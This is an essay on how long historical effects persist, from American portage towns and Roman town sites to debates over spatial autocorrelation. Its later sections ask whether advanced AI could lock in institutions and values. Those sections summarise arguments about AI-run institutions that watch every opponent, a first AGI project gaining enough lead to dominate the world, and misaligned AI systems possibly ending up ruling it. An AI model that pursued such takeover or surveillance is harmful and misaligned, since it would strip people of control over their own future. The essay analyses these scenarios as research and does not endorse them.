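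Portage faded long ago. The average fall-line county had 13.1 per cent of the water-transport jobs along its river in 1880 and 2.6 per cent in 1930. The towns did not shrink relative to their neighbours, as they should have if they had depended on those jobs. The ratio of their density to that of other places was over 50 per cent higher in the late twentieth century than before 1870. Since about 1930 they have grown at the same rate as other places of similar density.

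Bleakley and Lin favour the explanation that people and firms want to be near one another, and gather in an existing town because it is the obvious choice among many equally suitable sites. Allen and Donaldson's model allows permanent effects in this kind of process, because the benefits of size outweigh the drawbacks of crowding. Another possible explanation is that early residents left behind assets that were too valuable to abandon. Housing doesn't appear to be such an asset, since little of today's stock dates from the portage era, and housing in these cities is neither more plentiful nor cheaper than in equally dense places. But Bleakley and Lin can't rule out some large asset they did not measure.

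### Japanese regions and Roman towns

Japan's regions have kept much of their order by population density for far longer. Davis and Weinstein ranked 39 regions by density at various dates and compared each ranking with that of 1998, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Year | Rank correlation with 1998 | Population share of the five largest regions |
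|---|---|---|
| 725 | 0.71 | 20% |
| 1600 | 0.83 | 30% |
| 1872 | 0.78 | 18% |
| 1920 | 0.93 | 25% |
| 1998 | 1.00 | 41% |

Japan began to industrialise around 1872, and the transition mostly preserved the ranking of its regions by size. The ranking did move further towards the modern one in the next 48 years than in the previous eleven centuries, although part of this shift may come from a change in boundaries, since the figures up to 1872 use the old provinces. Industry had a larger effect on concentration, as the share of the five largest regions more than doubled.

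The persistence of Japan's settlement pattern doesn't show that early settlement caused later settlement. A coastal plain suited rice farmers in 725 and factory owners in 1920, so the same regions could have led in both periods even if the earlier pattern had influenced nobody. Davis and Weinstein favour this explanation. The portage towns are better evidence that the past itself matters, because they remained after their natural advantage disappeared. Bleakley and Lin suggest that geography may matter more in Japan because its regions vary more than the flat land around the American sites they studied.

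After the Western Roman Empire fell, town life collapsed in Britain but continued in France. *Resetting the Urban Network* (Michaels and Rauch, 2014) found that when British towns recovered, they were less often on Roman sites than French towns were, and that this is still true today. According to the blog post *stickiness of cities* (2017), 16 of France's 20 largest cities are on or near the site of a Roman town, compared with 2 of Britain's 20 largest.

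Starting again gave Britain new towns with better access to navigable water. By 1700, about 87 per cent of its urban population lived in towns with access to the sea, compared with 56 per cent in France. In *Resetting the urban network*, Michaels and Rauch conclude that history trapped many French towns in poor locations.

The comparison covers only two countries, and Britain's long coastline puts its towns closer to the sea wherever they are built. The counts also start from today's largest cities, so they don't show how many of France's Roman towns shrank into villages. Still, geography alone doesn't easily explain why so many French towns stayed where access to water was worse. The influence of the Roman choice of sites outlasted the industrial revolution in France, but in Britain a nullifying event, the collapse of urban life, had wiped out most of it more than a thousand years earlier.

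### When the leaders fall behind

A transition can also turn an advantage into a disadvantage. In 2002, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson described a "reversal of fortune" among the countries that Europeans colonised. Those with the densest populations and the most town-dwellers in 1500 tended to be the poorest by the late twentieth century.

They attribute this to institutions. Colonisers set up systems to extract wealth from rich countries, but in poorer and emptier places they were more likely to protect private property and encourage investment. *Time-varying persistence*, a post on the historical political economy blog Broadstreet, explains that these institutions made a large difference only once industrialisation offered new things to invest in. Comparing 1500 with 1650 might have shown that rich places stayed rich, but comparing 1500 with 1995 shows the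 opposite. The fading equation can't describe this reversal, because multiplying an effect by a positive ρ never changes its direction.

Worldwide, early wealth has more often been an advantage. Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, a survey of this research, reports that income per head in 1500 accounts for about 20 per cent of the variation between countries in 1998. Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong used an encyclopaedia of archaeology to score the technology of different parts of the world in 1000 BC, the year 0 and 1500 AD. They found that places with high scores at any of these dates are richer today.

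Voth doubts the result for 1000 BC. The scores for that date are poor predictors of technology in the year 0 or 1500, so it is hard to see how they could predict income today. The scoring for 1500 may also favour Europe. A country earned separate points for ships that crossed the Atlantic, the Indian Ocean and the Pacific, and more points for several kinds of firearm. Crossing an ocean depends on politics and money as well as on technology.

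Most inhabitants of the United States and Canada descend from people who lived elsewhere in 1500. The economists Louis Putterman and David Weil found that how long ago a country's farming and government began predicts its income much better if they count the history of its people's ancestors instead of its territory. So part of the reversal of fortune among places may have happened because migrants took skills and habits of government with them and passed them on to their descendants.

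### Are neighbouring places separate evidence?

These studies compare a map of the past with a map of the present. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Suppose the north of a country is richer than the south, and a medieval law applied only in the north. Data from two hundred towns may amount to little more than one comparison between north and south, even though they would seem to confirm that the law made places rich.

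Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how misleading it can be to ignore the resemblance between neighbouring places. They simulated 250 towns on two unrelated, smoothly varying maps. For estimating an average, those 250 towns carry about as much information as 12 independent ones. Researchers usually call a relationship significant if chance would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Without accounting for the resemblance between neighbours, Conley and Kelly found a significant relationship between the maps 38 per cent of the time.

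The economist Morgan Kelly (2019) tested 27 published studies by replacing each study's historical variable with random values that varied smoothly across the map, and counting how often they explained the present better than the real history did. Only about a quarter of the results held up. The reversal of fortune did well, with random values giving a better explanation about 3 per cent of the time. In another paper, *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied three basic checks for geographical trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

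Voth, who co-wrote some of the studies Kelly criticised, replied that Kelly had usually tested the first and simplest calculation in each paper, which left out controls for other influences. One paper Kelly tested attributed the higher literacy of Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia to Bible reading. Random maps beat the simple version 56 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of the time after Voth restored the original controls, including one for each of 35 districts. Voth also argued that economists already had an adequate correction for spatial autocorrelation, which the econometrician Timothy Conley devised in 1999.

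Conley then joined Kelly, and they addressed both points in the 2024 paper. They tested 30 studies with their full sets of controls, and used simulations to show that Conley's own correction still produces too many false positives when places resemble each other over long distances. They first added simple geographical trends to each study. They then described the trends more flexibly and grouped the places into a few large blocks, usually four, which they treated as roughly independent. The table gives the probability that chance alone would produce a relationship as strong as the one in the study.

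| Relationship | As published | Simple trends added | Flexible trends and large blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns in 1500 and income today, former colonies | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Technology in 1000 BC and income today | 0.002 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Distance from a Jesuit mission and literacy today | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Napoleonic blockade and growth of French cotton spinning | 0.006 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
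| Protestantism and literacy in Prussia | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Activity of the Spanish Inquisition and income today | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |

By the last method, only 2 of the 30 studies were significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The study of the Inquisition was one of them, but it failed when Conley and Kelly used a second method of comparing blocks. In about two-thirds of the studies they could divide into regions, at least one region showed an effect opposite to the overall result.

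A failed test doesn't show that history had no effect. With four blocks, an estimate has to be 3.2 times its standard error to count as significant, instead of the usual two or so, so real effects will often fail too. For Prussia, the flexible trends lowered the estimated effect of Protestantism by only about 16 per cent. The main change was to the estimate of how much independent evidence 452 neighbouring counties provide. Conley and Kelly say of the legacies of history that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand."

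Controls for geography can also remove the differences that a theory is meant to explain. For the reversal of fortune, the simple trends include a separate allowance for each large region of the world, so they mostly compare countries within a region, such as Mexico and Peru. But Acemoglu and his co-authors care most about contrasts between regions, such as the one between Mexico and Canada. The critics could reply that the evidence for the theory then comes from a handful of regions rather than dozens of countries.

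The French cotton study has a similar problem. About 93 per cent of the difference in protection between regions follows a smooth geographical pattern, because the blockade was more effective in the north than in the south. Controlling for that pattern leaves little variation from which to estimate the effect of protection. This test does not cover Juhász's comparison with wool and leather, which still supports the study's result, but that result is less certain than it appears from the original figures.

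Neither Kelly's test nor the later one with Conley included the portage towns. Bleakley and Lin allowed for smooth trends across the map and grouped their data into 53 river basins to calculate the margin of error. They also tested made-up portage sites further upriver and found no clear effect there. Neighbouring basins aren't fully independent, so the margin of error may still be too narrow. But a smooth regional trend can't easily produce a narrow peak of population at the same point on one river after another, which makes the portage towns the most convincing case of survival in this section.

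### Effects that disappear and return

What researchers find also depends on when they look. Ottoman armies plundered many Austrian towns during their advances on Vienna in 1529 and 1683. Through the twentieth century, these towns were no more right-wing than others. Then in 2005 the far-right Freedom Party began to campaign against Turkish membership of the European Union, and it gained more support in these towns than elsewhere. Street names and coats of arms had preserved the memory of the attacks for centuries without any visible effect on how people voted.

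A study co-written by Voth found a similar effect in Greece. During the debt crisis, sales of German cars fell most in areas where German troops had massacred civilians in the Second World War. Sales before the crisis had shown no sign of hostility.

These cases show that an effect can seem to have vanished and still return when conditions change. But researchers who can choose the end date can also fool themselves more easily, because they have more chances to find a striking result. The Austrian effect also needed a political party to revive it. If the sieges and a campaign more than three centuries later were both necessary, crediting the whole result to the sieges would be misleading.

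### Did anyone intend the effects that lasted?

The portage towns lasted because they had found other uses before portage disappeared. By 1850, water transport provided only about 1.5 per cent of jobs in the fall-line counties. Richmond had become a centre for trading and processing tobacco, and growers kept sending their crop there even after trains could have taken it straight to the coast. Portage towns with more literate people and a wider range of industries also seem to have adapted better. Kure, the Japanese naval town, had no comparable second use when the navy stopped ordering ships.

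Old choices also survived partly because the new technology worked about as well with them as with any other. A railway could serve Richmond as easily as a town twenty miles away, and steam locomotives could run on the track width of horse-drawn coal carts. Many French towns, however, survived despite poor access to water. Moving a whole town would have been very expensive, and nobody living there would have gained much by moving alone.

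Most of the lasting effects were by-products. Traders stopped at the rapids because they had to, and the inquisitors were not trying to make Spanish towns poorer. William Byrd, the planter who founded Richmond, chose its site deliberately, but he wrote in 1733 that the falls of the James and the Appomattox were "naturally intended for Marts". If the site's advantages were that obvious, somebody else would probably have built a town there.

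Lyon is a stronger candidate. The Roman Senate ordered its foundation in 43 BC, and it is still one of France's largest cities, though a town might have grown up there anyway because two large rivers meet at the site. The decision affected where people later built silk workshops and chemical plants, but there is no sign that it affected how silk or chemicals are made.

The Jesuit missions in South America come closest to an intervention whose intended effect outlasted industrialisation. The Jesuits put unusual effort into schooling the Guaraní people in what are now Paraguay, Argentina and Brazil, until the Spanish and Portuguese crowns expelled them in the eighteenth century. The economist Felipe Valencia Caicedo found that areas near their missions still have more education and higher incomes, while areas near Franciscan missions, which emphasised teaching less, do not. But the missions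 were built up over generations rather than created by one decision. Also, in Kelly's test, about half of the random maps explained modern literacy better than the missions did.

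## Could advanced AI make early choices permanent?

The Jesuits could teach the Guaraní, but they could not stop two kings from expelling them or decide what later generations would teach. Anyone who has tried to make their choices permanent has faced similar limits, because people die, their successors disagree with them, and rivals or rebels interfere. If advanced AI removed these limits, the long record of interventions whose effects faded would be a poor guide to the future. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot.

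The comparison shows only that a long period of change can end. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* makes a more detailed case, starting with why past governments did not last.

| Cause of past change | Example | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or pressure from outside | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems need not die, and medicine might end ageing |
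| Technology that favours new values | Farming encouraged hierarchy, and printing helped Protestantism spread | People may eventually have invented everything important |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and officials |

Death from ageing may do little to limit how long dictators rule. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most lose power in some other way first. A government that wanted to last would therefore have to deal with all four causes, not just death.

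### How an institution could keep its goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They don't assume that this AI is far more intelligent than people, or that stable institutions would be possible as soon as it exists.

An institution first needs a record of its goals that is detailed enough to cover situations nobody foresaw. Writing is a poor way to keep such a record. For example, we can't tell from the Bible what its writers would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology. A mind holds much more detail than a text, so the founders could store digital copies of their own brains, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that had questioned them at length about difficult cases. Later officials could then ask the copies or the AI system what to do.

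The record must also survive damage, and digital storage makes this fairly easy. Suppose each copy of a single bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping each year, independently of the others, and a computer restores the majority version every year. With three copies, the majority is wrong in about 0.03 per cent of years. With eleven, the chance that the majority is ever wrong in a million years is about 0.04 per cent. Protecting ten trillion bits equally well takes about twenty more copies, and modern error-correcting codes need much less space than plain copying. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would keep copies all over the world. Only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy the record.

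A stored goal also needs someone to act on it. In Finnveden and colleagues' scheme, AI systems would command the army, run the power stations and do every other job the institution depends on, so it would no longer need the cooperation of people who might turn against it. This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Nobody has solved it, but a stable institution would only need to solve an easier version. Human-level systems with values close to the founders' would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive if the institution was strong enough to ban competing systems. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world, which might be just as hard to reverse.

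Natural disasters are one remaining threat. Ord estimates the chance that one destroys humanity or permanently ends civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation would have only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that an AI civilisation would be much hardier, since it wouldn't catch diseases and could use nuclear power through the dark years after an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption.

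Human opponents are another threat, but the institution could assign an AI system to watch each of them. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. A hundredfold fall in price would bring that below $900 a year. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about computer security, because a single attack might do more damage in a highly centralised world. They see no certain defence against alien civilisations or the eventual exhaustion of usable energy.

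They are most confident about storing information and preventing disruption, and less confident that AI systems would keep the right goals. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. The argument about surviving opponents applies only to an institution that already dominates the world, for example because most of the major powers agreed to create it. These are claims about what is feasible, and they do not claim that people will build such an institution. They also allow that people who thought for long enough might reach similar values from many starting points, in which case the starting point would matter little.

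### More control and less disruption

*Persistent Path-Dependence* adds several other ways for people to influence the distant future, and divides them into two groups. The first group gives people more control. Besides running institutions with AGI, rulers could live indefinitely. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People could also choose the values of the AI systems, and perhaps the children, who come after them. If a dictator's subjects were all designed to agree with him, he would not need to spy on them. Finally, people could edit their own minds, so a believer might make sure that no evidence could change his faith.

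The second group reduces disruption. Once people have invented everything important, new technology can no longer upset a government, and a single world power would have no outside rivals. Several powers could also keep what they have if territory became much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill thinks this may be true of star systems, so whoever settles them first could hold them indefinitely. He calculates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

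Some of these technologies could also make the world less stable. A reader of MacAskill's shorter essay *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better…?* objected that designing new beings and editing minds would work like faster evolution. Another pointed out that many who want such technologies want them for exploration and change. The same tools can hold values fixed or alter them quickly, depending on what their owners want.

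Rulers could pass the point of no return before anyone has the technology to keep control permanently, if each period in power gives them enough time to find a way to extend it. Suppose a new world government will very probably stay in power for 10 years. In that time it finds a way to stay for another 20, and during those 20 it finds a way to stay for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

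To reach escape velocity, a government must keep lowering its risk of losing power as well as lengthening its terms. If the risk is 10 per cent in every term, the government has only about a 17 per cent chance of surviving the 17 terms it needs to reach a million years. If the risk instead halves each term, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, the chance that the government never loses power is about 81 per cent. Rulers could keep lowering the risk only if the technologies above worked well.

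In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill suggests that the same process could have good results. For example, a country might pause AI development for a month, use the time to think, and then extend the pause. A reader, Jacob Watts, replied that a ruler who wants power will probably still want it next year, but people who pause to reflect may change their minds about pausing. He added that a series of ever longer temporary constitutions is a way of sliding into lock-in.

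MacAskill expects the variance of the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. An expected fall of a third could mean, for example, a one-in-three chance that events this century settle the future's value completely and a two-in-three chance that they settle nothing. The estimate is his own judgement and does not come from a model.

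*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, a reply to the series that includes *Persistent Path-Dependence*, accepts that events this century could have lasting effects. It objects that MacAskill has not shown that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good or bad. For instance, people who live forever might learn from their mistakes and become much wiser. The objection leaves open whether one act can change the long-run course of technology, since an effect can last even if nobody predicted whether it would be good, but it matters much more to someone deciding which act to attempt.

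### Would competition undo it?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's earlier book on the long-term future, the economist Robin Hanson argued that living forever would not keep anyone's values fixed. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it still "rots". Immortality doesn't bring power either, because many immortal beings could compete with one another. A permanent order would need a single power that kept its values and also took over the world. Hanson thinks MacAskill offered only one scenario that might produce this, in which an AI system very quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he doubts it will happen.

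Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how a takeover might happen without anyone planning it. If AI improved very quickly after the first AGI project succeeded, and the project could keep improving it without outside help, the project might gain a large enough lead to disarm every other country. But other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, and a government could seize a private project on its territory. Forethought says only that we can't rule out improvement this fast. A lead of about three months, like the one the best public model has over the best open one, would bring world domination only if progress became much faster than it is now.

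In *Will humanity choose its future?*, Assadi (2025) shares Dafoe's view that competition can produce a world almost nobody wanted. A world government, strong cooperation between many countries, or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle prevent this, and Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid such a future without at least one of them. This supports Hanson's view that competition is the main obstacle, but the last two solutions would not require a single ruler.

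Hanson also pointed out that even a power that ruled the Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This is a good objection to the word "forever", but it hardly matters here, because a billion years is about five million times as long as the time since the industrial revolution. He was no more optimistic about stability in October 2026, when he wrote that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find new ways to adapt.

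In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky (2021) calls lock-in a weak part of his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He thinks technology could greatly reduce the changes that come from death, new generations, disorder and natural disasters. But he sees no particular reason technology would stop governments from attacking one another. Competition might still end if the first country with advanced AI gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead, if the major powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if defence became easy.

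He adds that a society can reject lock-in and still accept it later, but may never be able to reverse even a brief acceptance. If the chance of accepting it were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of lock-in within a thousand years would be 63 per cent. This assumes that acceptance is irreversible, which Hanson disputes.

Karnofsky thinks most of his case would hold without lock-in, because this century could still determine how a world run by humans gives way to one run by digital people or AI systems. That would make the century important, but it wouldn't help an earlier intervention last. Without lock-in, the intervention's effects could keep fading after the transition as they did before.

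Competition threatens locked-in technologies more than locked-in ultimate goals. One reader who replied to MacAskill argued that those who lock in their choices will lose to those who can still change. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI systems might be equally good at gaining resources and winning conflicts whatever their ultimate goals are. If so, a government could keep the same religion for a million years and still replace its weapons every decade. But if it also kept using the same type of reactor or computer chip, it would give its rivals an advantage.

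### Could the goals stay the same?

Error correction prevents accidental damage to stored data, but not changes that come from learning. An AI system that runs an institution has to learn new facts and skills. If its goals were stored in a separate file, it could learn without changing them. In humans, values seem to be spread across many habits, feelings and ways of thinking, so a new experience can change them. AGI may be similar.

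*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that no living organism keeps its values in a separate module. Evolution has produced many partial guides to survival, such as hunger and fear, which respond to different situations. Today's language models learn from texts by people who disagree, and the paper maintains that nobody can reduce the values in those texts to a single consistent goal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that the final goals of systems far beyond human level become hard to predict. Designers may still be able to build an AI with a separate store of goals, but both points make it unsafe to assume that they will.

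Finnveden and colleagues take drift seriously and suggest ways to contain it. The institution could frequently reset its AI systems to an earlier version that it had tested thoroughly. Systems that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot. For an important decision, the institution could start many copies of the original system, give them the facts in different orders, and take a majority vote. (If AI systems can suffer, some of these methods might be seriously wrong, as the three acknowledge.)

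Voting among copies removes random errors, but it doesn't help if the same argument persuades every copy. To prevent that, the institution could keep its systems away from the argument, forbid philosophy, or stop technological progress so that no unfamiliar situations arise. Only an institution without serious rivals could sustain such measures for long, so this solution to drift requires having already solved the problem of competition. Stopping progress too early might also prevent the institution from escaping the Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

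Even if the goals never change, people may disagree about what they require. For example, the meaning of "preserving democracy" is unclear in a society where a country can create millions of digital citizens in a day. A newly started copy of the original system would have to learn a lot about that society before it could judge, and its verdict might depend on what it learned first. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that one central source could settle unclear cases to prevent conflict between different parts of the institution. However, the founders might not have agreed with that source's decisions.

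MacAskill compares an AGI that enforces a constitution to a court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means. But Madison and Hamilton disagreed about that when they were alive, and a perfect record of their minds would have preserved the dispute. In 1791, three years after they finished defending the Constitution together in print, Madison argued in Congress that it didn't permit a national bank, while Hamilton persuaded President Washington that it did.

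In practice, the institution might leave such questions to living people. In the most obvious arrangement for the first AGI project, according to *AGI and World Government*, the project's governing board decides unclear cases and can change the constitution. The rules would then last only as long as successive boards wanted to keep them.

### From possible lock-in to a particular choice

None of these objections shows that lasting control is impossible. But even if people could make important outcomes permanent after AGI, they might not preserve a particular standard or research programme from before AGI, and it might not affect what they did preserve.

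MacAskill gives an example of how AI could extend the influence of an early choice into the very distant future. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into the Constitution, and those values have lasted over two centuries in a modified but recognisable form while the country became much more powerful. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and AGI then enforces institutions based on those values, the founders will have influenced the very distant future in a direction they would have liked. MacAskill calls this outcome possible rather than likely.

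The values would have to survive until AGI arrives, and the people in power then would have to hold those values and choose to preserve them. Otherwise, the technology for lock-in might preserve different values. That could happen if China took the lead or if the American government no longer cared about the Constitution.

It is also uncertain how much credit the founders deserve. The original Constitution protected slavery, and later Americans abolished slavery after a civil war. AGI would enforce the modern version, which owes much to people born long after 1787. Liberal ideas were also spreading in Britain and France. If a different American constitution, or a different leading country, would have led to similar values, the founders' choice made less difference than its long survival suggests.

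The people who first gain the power to make outcomes permanent might also reconsider earlier choices. *AGI and World Government* favours a temporary arrangement that member countries would renegotiate after a set number of years, as happened with Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. People would then design the permanent arrangement with help from AGI.

Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) argues for settling some things earlier. As long as neither the United States nor China knows which of them will lead, both could gain by promising to share power or resources, just as a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract only before lightning strikes. A reader doubted that the stronger side would keep its promise. Such an agreement would need a means of enforcement that the winner could not switch off.

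Lock-in is less likely to preserve a technical standard than a constitution. An institution trying to preserve its goals has good reason to improve its tools, so it could enforce the same laws for a million years while replacing every railway, reactor and network protocol it started with. A standard might have a lasting effect if it became part of how AI systems store and check their goals. A research programme might have a lasting effect if it determined which country built AGI first, even if nobody used the programme's inventions afterwards. To credit the programme with that effect, we would need to know which country would have built AGI first without it, and what that country would have chosen to preserve.

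## What must hold for a standard or research programme begun today to keep its influence?

Some standards and research programmes begun today are more likely to last than others, even though nobody starting one can know who will hold power after a transition. In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that many have any real chance. Longtermism is the view that in many decisions the best option is whatever is best for the distant future, and Thorstad argues that this holds for far fewer decisions than its supporters think. Two of his arguments, which he calls rapid diminution and washing out, apply to any attempt to change the long-run course of technology.

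### Are lasting effects too rare?

Rapid diminution means that the probability of an effect falls faster than its size grows. Suppose an act has a 10 per cent chance of an effect of size 1, and the chance falls a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in size. Effects of size 10 then add a tenth as much to the expected total as effects of size 1, and effects of size 100 add a hundredth as much. But if the chance halves with each tenfold increase, each larger size adds five times as much as the one before, so the largest effects make up most of the expected total.

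Thorstad thinks the chance of lasting influence usually falls fast over time. He relies on the bombing studies, in which most of the damage faded within decades, and on criticism of studies that claim to find effects lasting for centuries. He accepts that a few old causes may still matter, such as the plough, through its influence on how men and women divide work. But most of these causes, like the African slave trade, also had short-term effects of similar importance.

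This evidence shows that lasting effects are uncommon, but not how uncommon. If one act in a thousand had a very long effect, a researcher who examined a hundred acts would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding none. The expected value of trying depends on whether the true figure is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and such studies can't distinguish between the two. An average over all acts is also a poor guide to one that somebody chose because it seemed likely to last. Choosing well is difficult, however. Stephenson's gauge lasted, but in the 1820s it would have taken unusual foresight to pick it out from all the other decisions railway engineers were making.

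### Do good and bad effects cancel?

Washing out means that an act's possible good and bad effects largely cancel in expectation. Thorstad's example is the Roman sack of Carthage, which surely changed history, though it is still hard to say whether for better or worse. Forecasts 20 to 30 years ahead have a mixed record, and Thorstad knows of no studies that test forecasts over centuries outside a few scientific fields.

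He illustrates the problem with a model by the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. Before seeing any forecast, we assume that an act is as likely to do good as harm. If a forecast then puts its value at s, our best estimate is

s / (1 + variance of forecast errors / variance of true values)

When the errors have nine times the variance of the true values, a forecast of +100 becomes an estimate of +10.

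The estimate is smaller but still positive, so the act with the best forecast is still the best choice among acts with equally unreliable forecasts. An act with a smaller but well-measured near-term benefit may be better. Washing out is therefore a strong objection to claims that long-term effects outweigh everything else, but a weaker one to the claim that one act can change the course of technology, because that claim doesn't require the change to be good.

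Thorstad allows exceptions, such as the Space Guard Survey, which the US Congress funded in the 1990s. It has found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. He treats it as an exception because astronomers can predict orbits well and human extinction would be permanent. Using the lowest estimate he cites of how many people will ever live, he puts the cost at about $7 per future life, compared with several thousand dollars to save a life today. The inputs he lists seem to give about $42,000, because the $7 figure omits the one-in-6,000 chance per century that such an asteroid strikes. Still, if the estimate of future lives were a hundred times higher, the survey would again cost less per life than saving people today, and some of the estimates he cites are far higher than that.

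### How rare must nullifying events be?

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney quantifies doubts about persistence. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to prevent human extinction would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, which he chose as a very cautious estimate.

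After those thousand years, nullifying events, after which the state of the world no longer depends on what the $1 million did, happen at a constant average rate of r per year. Some undo the difference the work made, as when humanity later dies out from another cause. Others produce the same result without the work, as when another intelligent species evolves and builds a civilisation. The chance that none has happened after a further t years is e^(−rt).

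If humanity stays on Earth, the expected value of the long-term work is roughly

p × V / r

where p is the increase in the chance of survival and V is the value of each year of civilisation, which Tarsney sets at 6 billion years of healthy life. Making nullifying events ten times rarer makes the work ten times as valuable. If humanity settles other stars, V keeps growing, and over some ranges the same change makes the work ten thousand times as valuable.

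| Assumptions | Long-term work does more good if r is below | Average wait for a nullifying event |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth | 0.000000012 per year | 83 million years |
| Humanity settles other stars | 0.000135 per year | 7,400 years |
| Humanity stays on Earth, but p is 5,000 times and V 100 times as large | 0.006 per year | 170 years |

Tarsney doesn't claim to know r, but he shows that even small chances of a favourable world can decide the comparison. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that r would then be at most one in a million, the long-term work is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. He concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for anyone willing to act on tiny probabilities of enormous gains, and that it otherwise depends on empirical claims that are plausible but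 far from obvious.

r is probably much higher for a standard or research programme than for extinction. Tarsney expects changes to institutions and values to be easier to undo, and easier for others to achieve later. The rates of these two kinds of nullifying event add together. If there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that a rival replaces a standard, and a 0.5 per cent chance each year that people would by then have adopted the same standard anyway, r is 1 per cent and the effect has a half-life of about 69 years.

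### Six conditions

For someone to choose a standard or programme now and reasonably expect it to matter after a transition, six things need to be true:

1. It would not soon have happened anyway.
2. It reinforces itself.
3. What it changes still matters after the transition.
4. Successors copy it.
5. Later and more capable actors do not undo it.
6. People can foresee the direction of its effect.

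What counts as "soon" depends on the date of the transition. If somebody else would have set the same standard before then, the world enters the transition with it either way. Setting the standard now is much more valuable if it would otherwise have arrived just after the transition than if it would have arrived just before.

A standard that reinforces itself is more likely to last until the transition, but may not survive it. The difficulty of relearning a keyboard protected QWERTY. If AI systems could take an afternoon to rewrite all the software that uses a standard, the standard would lose much of this kind of protection. People would still have to agree on a new standard, though AI might make that easier too.

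A standard or research programme can survive and still lose its influence. *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad*, a blog post from 2022, gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who left money to Boston and Philadelphia to collect interest for 200 years. The funds grew as planned, to about $5 million and $2 million, but most of the money went to a private college, which made little difference compared with what Franklin did in his lifetime. The post also cites the Ford Foundation, whose later managers kept its name and money but not its aims, and took it in a political direction that members of the Ford family disliked.

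Readers of the post replied with examples of success, including the constitutional amendment that abolished American slavery. One also pointed out that nobody has collected a representative sample of such efforts, so neither list shows how often they succeed.

More capable successors may undo a choice because they understand it better. This is often good, and a founder who wants mistakes corrected shouldn't want every choice to last. Choices are most likely to last when nobody gains much by changing them, as with which side of the road people drive on, but such choices also tend to matter least.

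The last condition doesn't affect whether an influence lasts, but without it people have no reason to prefer one act to its opposite.

### What are the chances of survival?

An invented example shows how these conditions combine. Suppose a standard has a 1 per cent chance each year of disappearing during the 20 years before a transition, a 20 per cent chance of surviving the transition, and a 0.01 per cent chance each year of disappearing in the 1,000 years after it. The chance that it survives the whole period is

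0.99^20 × 0.2 × 0.9999^1000 = 0.82 × 0.2 × 0.90, or about 15 per cent

If there is also only a 30 per cent chance that it would not have happened anyway, the chance that it both survives and makes a difference is about 4 per cent.

| Yearly chance of disappearing after the transition | Survives | Survives and would not have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 15% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2% |
| 1% | 7 in a million | 2 in a million |

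In the last row, the world is no more stable after the transition than before it. Early choices then have almost no chance of lasting a thousand years, even if they survive the transition. The case for very long influence therefore depends heavily on the claim that AGI-run institutions, or something like them, could make the world far more stable.

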